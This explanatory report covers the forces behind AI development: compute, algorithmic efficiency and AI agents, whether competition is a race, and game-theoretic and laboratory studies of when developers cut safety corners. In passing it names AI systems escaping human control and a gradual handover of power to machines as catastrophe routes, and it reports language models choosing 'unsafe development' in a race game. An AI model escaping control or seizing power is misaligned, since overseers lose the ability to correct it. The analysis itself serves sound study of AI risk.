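# Competition for computing power, algorithmic progress and the spread of AI agents as drivers of AI development

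## Computing power, algorithms, AI agents and the idea of a race

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Building one takes specialised chips, data, skilled staff and a lot of money. People often give three reasons why these systems keep improving. Companies and governments compete for computing power. Researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, spread through the economy, where they earn money and take over some of the work of AI research. Many people also describe this process as a race, or as inevitable.

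Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A company may buy chips because its customers want more service, without pressure from a rival. A strong trend can still be easy to interrupt. Testing the claims therefore requires fairly exact terms, starting with those for the physical input.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. Engineers count it in chips or in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

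Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model. During training, the model processes a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes a mistake. The most compute-intensive stage can use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A chatbot's model goes through this training before the public can use it.

Experimental compute is the computing power a developer uses for research runs that do not directly produce a released model. For example, a team that suspects a model learns better when trained on easy examples before hard ones might train a dozen small models each way, compare their scores and delete them all. Customers never see those models, but training them occupies chips just as training a released model does.

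Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a trained model. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone asks an AI system to plan a trip, and the model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. The chips run for as long as the model is writing, so models that first write out intermediate reasoning steps need more compute for each answer. Developers use inference to serve customers and also for their own work, such as when an employee asks a model for help with research code.

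The split matters because chip time spent on one use cannot be spent on another. The number of chips sold shows how much compute exists, but is little help in predicting how fast the next model will improve unless one knows how the owners divide that compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the three uses for this reason. In their account, training compute raises a model's capabilities directly, while experimental compute and the inference compute researchers use in their own work help them find better algorithms.

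### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as the performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If this year's best method matches GPT-2 with a third of the compute that last year's best method needed, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The gains come from better network designs, training methods and choices of data. Some writers also count savings in running a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper, gives a definition that covers both training and running a model, then narrows it to training. The narrower sense matters for what follows.

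Effective compute puts the two quantities together:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines effective compute as the increase in training compute that a developer would have needed to match a given model's performance if algorithms had not improved. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, effective compute doubles every year, even without new chips. The measure goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI paper that combined hardware growth and efficiency gains into one estimate for the largest AI experiments of 2012 to 2018.

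If a lab has five times as much compute for training its best model as it had a year earlier, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for any given result, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold. It can now achieve what would have taken 15 times its original compute with the old methods. If both rates hold, effective compute will be 225 times the original level after two years and 3,375 times after three. The rates are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, but published estimates are of roughly this size.

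Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the growth can be divided between them. In the example, compute accounts for about 59 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for the other 41. If the stock of chips in the example were frozen, effective compute would still triple each year, provided that research did not suffer. That is a large assumption, since researchers need experimental compute to find algorithmic improvements.

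Effective compute measures an input, and fifteen times as much of it does not make a model fifteen times as capable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also lists some problems with the formula. One is that progress can be scale-dependent. An innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a model with 10^5 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by a factor of ten for one with 10^15. Efficiency then can't be treated as a separate multiplier, because a lab that lost its largest computers would lose part of its efficiency too. Another problem is that algorithms may get better at reproducing what AI can already do faster than they extend what the best AI can do. A single figure for effective compute doesn't separate these two kinds of progress, although the first helps developers who are catching up and the second helps those in the lead.

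### AI agents, and how the forces might feed one another

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. For example, a chatbot can write an itinerary, while an agent given a budget and a set of dates can search for trains, compare hotels, fill in the booking forms and try another hotel if the first is full.

Developers build an AI agent by surrounding an ordinary model with software, or "scaffolding", that gives it access to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's file system. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and it picks an action. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model picks again. Every turn of this loop uses inference compute, so a long task can use far more than a single answer. Agents can be commercial products, research tools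 or both. Bengio and colleagues list several, including Claude Code, which writes software, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new algorithms.

Unlike compute and algorithms, which are inputs to AI development, agents are one of its outputs. They become an input only if their earnings or labour go back into building the next model. Bengio and colleagues also name data as a driver of progress, alongside compute and algorithms, and a shortage of good data could hold back a developer who had plenty of both.

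Computing power, algorithms and AI agents might reinforce one another. More compute lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms let the lab get more out of each chip. More compute and better algorithms both produce more capable models, which make more capable agents. Customers pay for the agents, and the lab spends the revenue on more chips. The lab's staff also use agents for research, which may bring the next algorithmic improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe both feedback loops, one through research and one through revenue, in a formal model whose behaviour depends on the strength of each link. A weak link can stall a loop, for example if agents help with only part of the research or experiments have to wait for chips.

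### Who is competing

Frontier labs train the most capable AI models of their time, and the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, own data centres and rent out the machines in them. Chip makers supply the hardware. Nvidia designs many of the chips that AI developers use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. These groups overlap. Google trains frontier models, runs a cloud business and designs its own AI chips. Labs also rent machines from competitors, as Anthropic does from SpaceXAI, which develops its own models. A firm that rents to a rival earns money when that rival grows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race between them.

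States fund, buy and regulate AI, and they decide which chips may cross borders. Chatham House (2026), a foreign-policy institute in London, describes the United States and China as still dominant in AI development. A government's aims for AI may differ from those of its companies. For example, a lab can profit from selling to foreign customers that its government would prefer not to have the technology.

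### Ordinary competition, innovation races and arms races

In ordinary competition, a firm that comes second can still make money. A phone maker that releases a good handset six months after its rival will still sell handsets. Rivalry puts pressure on firms, but their customers also give them a reason to improve their products.

In an innovation race, all or most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Patents are the standard example. If two drug companies pursue the same compound and one secures the patent, the other may have spent its money for nothing. AI development would fit this description only if an early lead lasted. A lead might last if the leader's models sped up its own research enough to keep followers behind, or if customers found it hard to switch, but it might not if followers could copy the leader cheaply.

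In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does. Before 1914, Britain responded to the growth of the German navy by building more battleships, in a costly contest that lasted until the war. An arms race has no finishing line. Each side wants to be strong relative to its rival, so both can spend heavily and end up about where they began.

One way to tell the three apart is to ask what a developer would do if its rivals stopped for good. An ordinary competitor would keep building for its customers, perhaps with less urgency. A firm in an innovation race would still want the prize but could take its time. A firm in a pure arms race would no longer have a reason to build. A firm is racing only if it develops as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Speed alone doesn't show this, since a firm may also build as fast as it can because its customers are eager.

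The classic idea of an arms race doesn't fit AI well. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon like a missile or a tank. States may still hurry to adopt such a technology, since early industrialisers gained economic and then military power over latecomers. They may also skimp on testing if they believe they are in a race, whether or not they are.

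Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), studied 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and propose a middle category, the "geopolitical innovation race". They define an arms race as one in which states act as single units, security is the motive, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the technology is a weapon. In a geopolitical innovation race, networks of firms, governments and research institutes compete but also cooperate, and their motives include wealth and status. The category is useful because it allows for mixed cases. For example, two governments might be in something like an arms race over military uses while their companies compete for office customers in the ordinary way. Whether people should use the word "race" at all is a separate, political dispute. Critics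 such as Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argue that us-against-them talk gives China a reason to join in.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They were urging that the race be prevented, so by "inevitable" they cannot have meant that nothing could be done. The word has at least three meanings in debates about AI, and evidence for a claim in one sense may not support it in another.

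The strongest meaning is that AI development is *unstoppable*, so that not even the leading governments acting together could halt it. Historians can test this by studying earlier technologies that states or scientists tried to restrain, and economists can study what happens when a government cuts off the supply of chips or a town refuses a data centre. Growth models are also relevant, because a process that could accelerate without additional chips or researchers would be harder to stop by restricting either. A single successful restraint would refute the claim that technologies can never be stopped, though it would not prove that AI can be. Failed attempts also need careful interpretation, since some were half-hearted.

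A different claim is that continuing is *dominant*, a term from game theory for a choice that serves an actor best whatever the others do. Even if this is true, everyone might be better off if all of them stopped, and a treaty with inspections and penalties could still make stopping possible by changing what each side stands to gain. Judging the claim requires knowing what a lab loses by slowing down alone and what it gains by pressing on after its rivals have slowed. Mathematical models of races, experimental games with real players and data on whether firms' spending responds to their rivals' spending all bear on this. Continuing is not dominant for a lab that would slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Nor is it dominant in a literal arms race, where each side builds only because the other does. People who call AI development an arms race and also say that every actor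 must continue whatever the others do are therefore making claims that are in tension.

The mildest meaning is that development will continue by *default*, unless someone deliberately acts to change it. Trends are the right evidence for this, including those in investment, chip production, efficiency and revenue from agents, together with anything that shows whether they can last. A chart that has risen steadily for ten years supports the default reading, but it doesn't show that development is unstoppable or even hard to stop, since nobody may have seriously tried in that time. Bengio and colleagues write that the trajectory of general-purpose AI "is not fixed" and that the choices of developers, governments and communities will shape it. One can accept that and still expect development to continue unless they choose to change course.

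## When rivals race and when they hold back, in theory and in laboratory games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and philosophers use it to work out when AI developers would cut corners to get ahead of a rival and when they would hold back. Their models give different answers, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the size of the prize, the nature of the danger and how much each developer knows about the others.

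### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses once how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and something in between if a rival wins safely. The more hostile the teams, the closer that last score is to 0.

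Suppose the best team leads the second by 0.2, both know it, and each considers a rival's victory no better than a disaster. The second team will then accept almost any danger to win. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its care to about 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe win half as highly as its own, the leader could raise its care to 0.4, reducing the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

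Extra teams can raise the risk because they shorten the typical lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best of two teams leads by a third on average, but the best of five leads by only a sixth. Knowing about rivals' capabilities can also raise the risk. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety will put it in front, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals can expect the same cut to improve its chance of winning only slightly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues call this an information hazard in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In the 2016 model, however, each team chooses only once, so it cannot react when a rival slows down or speeds up.

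### Two kinds of game

People who think a race is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose between racing and holding back, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The first table uses numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who wrote it down to represent a view they oppose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.)

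| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does, 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B races. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Suppose racing is so dangerous that even a developer who races alone does worse than it would if both it and its rival held back.

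| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes, which game theorists call Nash equilibria. If both players hold back, neither gains by switching to racing, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. The players' trust in each other determines which outcome they reach. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. A treaty or an inspector could help without changing any payoff, by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. That would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is sure that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

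### Does going fast serve a selfish developer?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI's future, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay for *Time*, that the second kind of game may describe AI development better. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get there if they all walk carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice for the whole crowd. She also suggested that the AI itself might win an AI race, whereas in a normal arms race at least one of the competitors can win.

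Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue from self-interest, at greater length. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: systems that escape control, deliberate misuse, a preventive war by a country afraid of falling behind, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on making AI do what its designers intend addresses only the first directly. The others need laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to develop, and a race leaves less time for that. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, since a developer that can't stop without falling behind has little reason to check whether it should.

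Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the winner could dominate everyone else, as supporters of racing usually expect. They argue that a small lead may not be enough. For example, an AI at level 30 might overpower rivals whose AI is at level 15, but not rivals at level 29. Rivals also have ways to stay close, such as stealing the leader's model, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging the leader's data centres.

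These arguments lower two payoffs in the first table, from 2 to 1 when both race and from 4 to 3 for racing alone. The authors conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is correct only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, a developer who races does as well as one who holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A developer with the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore still race. For restraint to be more stable, the payoff from racing alone has to fall below 3, as it does in the coordination game above. That could well be the case, since the authors say they left out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory.

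They also point out that a country can influence its rival's choice. Racing gives the rival a reason to race, while a country that holds back can still offer cooperation or threaten sabotage. In 2025, they saw no race to AGI under way, citing low government investment and the many frontier models that anyone could download.

Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that if AI can speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. A government that fears permanent domination by an authoritarian rival might race even if it thought that outcome unlikely. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so slower development would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very fast progress also makes it more likely that no human group stays in control, in which case nobody has the advantage. The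 two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a lead would last and whether the leader could control what it had built, and payoff tables can't settle either question.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Real developers watch each other and adjust rather than choosing once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with two firms that can change speed at any moment. They published the paper the same month that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI development.

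Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold.

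A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Suppose they are tied, exactly on the threshold. They can pace, which means advancing at speed *g* without danger, or race at speed 1.

The comparison is easiest if the hazard has one constant value, *h*, everywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace, profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If both race, profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but the firms run the risk *h*. With a discount rate *r*, which measures how much less a firm values later profits, the two options are worth the following for each unit of current profit:

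value of pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

value of racing = 1 / (*r* + *h* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

In the general case, where the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace *h* with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, but the rates are easiest to picture as annual. If the safety threshold rises at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and profits grow at 20 percent a year when both firms race (*α* − *β* = 0.2), the cutoff hazard is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year, or about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in any one year. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing and racing are both worth 5 at that cutoff. Racing is worth 6.7 if the hazard is 0.05, but only 3.3 if it is 0.2.

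Below the cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing, because either one can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does. Both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose, but the model leaves out their losses. A hazard of 0.09 a year would give a 59 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and two profit-seeking firms would still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about harm to society.

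Above the cutoff, both firms prefer pacing, yet racing can remain an equilibrium because a firm gives up more when it slows down alone. If both firms forgo some progress, each loses *α* from its own lower capability but gains *β* from its rival's. A firm that forgoes progress alone loses *α* without gaining *β*. Its rival keeps pushing the frontier, so it gains at most a short period of safety and gives up its lead. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

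Everyone racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, that cutoff is 0.25. Of the two patterns, only racing is stable below a hazard of 0.10 a year, both are stable between 0.10 and 0.25, and only pacing is stable above 0.25. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs drop to 0.04 and 0.10. More patient firms are also easier to restrain when the hazard grows with distance, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

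Even in the region where only pacing is stable, the leader may keep racing if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Statements by two AI executives fit the middle region. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, continuing is not a dominant strategy for their companies. But the statements are weak evidence, because neither man had to act on them.

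### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability.

The delay lets a firm promise to pace while secretly racing. If the delay is one year and *g* is 0.5, the firm gains half a year of full-speed progress before anyone notices. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't remove the lead. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting. Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain it however long the delay.

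An outside evaluator with access to a lab's unreleased models could shorten the delay. The paper mentions METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This benefit from knowing more about rivals seems to contradict the 2016 result that such knowledge raises risk, but teams in that model choose only once, so they can use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that keep adjusting can also use it to detect cheating, and fear of a response deters them from cheating.

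### Three labs in an 18-month scenario

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much labs would slow down under a shared rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

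The model's main inputs are scenario assumptions. The figures of 18 months and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe for development at full speed come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that labs in the model choose that share. The model takes the 18 months as given and calculates what would happen if the rules changed.

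| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

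The labs move faster than they would under the common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only a third of the loss that its speed inflicts on the three labs together. Gan compares these two forces by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percent. Bearing only a third of the loss triples it to 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize raises it further to 8.3 percent.

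The extra risk is harder to divide between the contest and the shared hazard, because each amplifies the other. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the shared hazard is removed first, only 39 percent of the gap is left to attribute to the contest. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the shared hazard for 35 percent. These shares depend on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

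In Gan's baseline model, adding labs makes each lab race harder. The baseline assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In this model, full openness would remove both reasons for racing. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward together. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This is an ideal case rather than a forecast, because real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it too.

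Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If one of the three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The White House accord of September 2026 has no effect on speed in this model because it does not limit speed.

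The figure of 69 months should be read with some caution. A research share of 0.06 percent is nearly a halt. Takeoff still finishes within six years only because the model assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold, even though the labs have nearly stopped improving their models. Delay is also worthwhile only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, neither racing labs nor labs setting a common rule would choose to slow down. The row with a 12-month limit shows a more plausible policy, under which the risk is still 47 percent.

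### When shared ruin restrains a race

Three other papers from 2026 identify conditions that must hold for a big enough catastrophe to scare everyone into stopping.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals may not hold back even when they expect to lose by deploying AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that it succeeds with a probability of 80 percent and is then worth 100 to whoever deploys first, and that failure costs every player 1,000. The first to deploy can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. The other player has no chance of the prize but shares the risk of failure, so it can expect −200. Going first loses less, so each player tries to do it. If failure cost 10,000, the gap between the two payoffs would still be 70, because the loss from failure is the same for both players and cancels out. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at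 an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the players would compare −130 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and would wait. Tan acknowledges this contrast with a RAND model in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable. The result also assumes that the winner takes nearly all of the prize. As the loser's share approaches half, the reason to go first disappears, so Tan recommends prize-sharing along with legal liability.

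A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to race. If a lab thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it will expect going first to lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, that adds 100 to the expected payoff from going first. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more the lab hurries. Two labs can each believe they are the more careful one, although they can't both be right.

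Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and a moratorium. They allow the harm from loss of control to exceed the value of winning, whereas in the 2016 model disaster was never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. They also assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a pausing state takes no such risk but may still reach superintelligence first. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm from loss of control is about 1.6 times the value of winning. Once the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value, each state would pause even if its rival raced. Between those figures the states are in a coordination game, where each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to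 pause.

If the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. At 70 percent of the full advantage, the lower figure falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. These numbers refer to the harm governments expect, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely or manageable has no reason to join a pause.

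*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that only further development is risky. A firm that stops keeps its profits and adds no new risk, but it can never restart. Because stopping is final and visible, a firm that stops first can count on its rival to follow once the danger is high enough. If both firms are rational and see each other perfectly, both will have stopped by the point where one more step would add more risk than profit even for a firm whose rival was not advancing.

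That result requires firms to trust each other as well as see what the other is doing. If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic that never stops, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. Better monitoring can backfire at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The main difference from Tan is what a firm expects its rival to do after the firm itself holds back.

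### What people did in a laboratory race

Modellers assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a simple online race in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

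The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Mutual unsafe play earned slightly more on average than mutual safe play in the lowest-risk group, but far less in the other two. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always played safe would each earn 59 points. Two who always played unsafe would each earn 68 points before accounting for the risk. After accounting for it, they would each average about 61 points in the lowest-risk group, 27 in the middle group and 7 in the highest-risk group.

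Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate task, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction, and unsafe play was almost identical at 60 and 90 percent. The researchers later added a group with a 10 percent maximum risk to test an idea from their model.

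They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was imitation, with participants more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a participant who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of playing unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. Participants who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

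The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The pattern did not hold for participants who had just played unsafe themselves. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and each choice depends on everything that came before it, so the results are worth testing in a new experiment but don't establish causes.

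### Language models as players

Both researchers then joined a larger team that had language models play the same game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 340 human players with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, humans played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent.

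GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54 percent, but players with similar averages can behave differently. A program that groups similar games found eleven common patterns of play and left 13 percent of the games outside all of them, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. Humans showed all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, and almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into two. The opponent's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

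In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent), as the human results might suggest. But when a sentence in the prompt described its company's executive as a strong risk-taker, the order reversed, and it played unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading.

It isn't clear that models follow the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may well do better. Still, a researcher who used language models in place of people in a race experiment would get results that depended heavily on the choice of model and prompt.

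### From players to companies and states

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, and unsafe play earned more in each round whatever the opponent did, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher reward. To separate the two, researchers would need a group that played alone for the same rewards. A reckless winner also risked only their own points, whereas in most of the models above a single failure ruins everyone.

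Unlike the participants, who knew the exact odds and saw each of their opponent's moves, AI companies don't know the chance of a catastrophe or what their rivals have built but not released. The theory suggests that both kinds of ignorance matter. Companies and states can also sign contracts, merge, lobby for regulation or agree to inspections, which the players could not. Nor does each company or state act as a single player. A lab's managers answer to investors, employees and customers who may disagree about how fast to move, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a government facing an election may act against its country's long-term interest.

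Placing real developers in one of Fudenberg and Koh's three regions requires knowing how much a lab's profit rises with its own progress, how much it falls with a rival's, and how large the hazard is. Data on revenue and spending could give rough estimates of the first two. Only expert guesses exist for the hazard, and they vary so widely that they could place developers in any of the three regions.

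## How compute, algorithms and agents feed one another in growth models

In the games described above, a developer chooses its own speed. Economists use growth models to work out what makes a given speed possible. These models describe how researchers, chips and money affect the rate at which AI improves, and how better AI adds to the supply of all three. For claims about inevitability, the most important possibility is self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues' term for AI progress that speeds up even when outside inputs such as researchers and chips stop growing.

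### Researchers and diminishing returns

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In their version, researchers improve algorithms, and each improvement adds to the stock of algorithmic efficiency. A larger stock may help researchers find the next improvement, because they can build on earlier discoveries. It may also make their work harder, because they have already used up the easy ideas.

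Economists measure such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. For example, if 1 percent more researchers produce 0.7 percent more improvement a year, the elasticity is 0.7. When the elasticities are constant, the model is

improvement per year = *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

where *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the exponents *λ* and *φ* are the two elasticities.

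If the number of researchers stays the same, *φ* determines whether the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls, stays constant or rises. Suppose efficiency has quadrupled. If *φ* is 0.5, researchers add twice as much efficiency each year as before, but to a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. If *φ* is 1, they add four times as much and the growth rate hasn't changed, which is exponential growth. If *φ* is 1.5, they add eight times as much and the growth rate has doubled.

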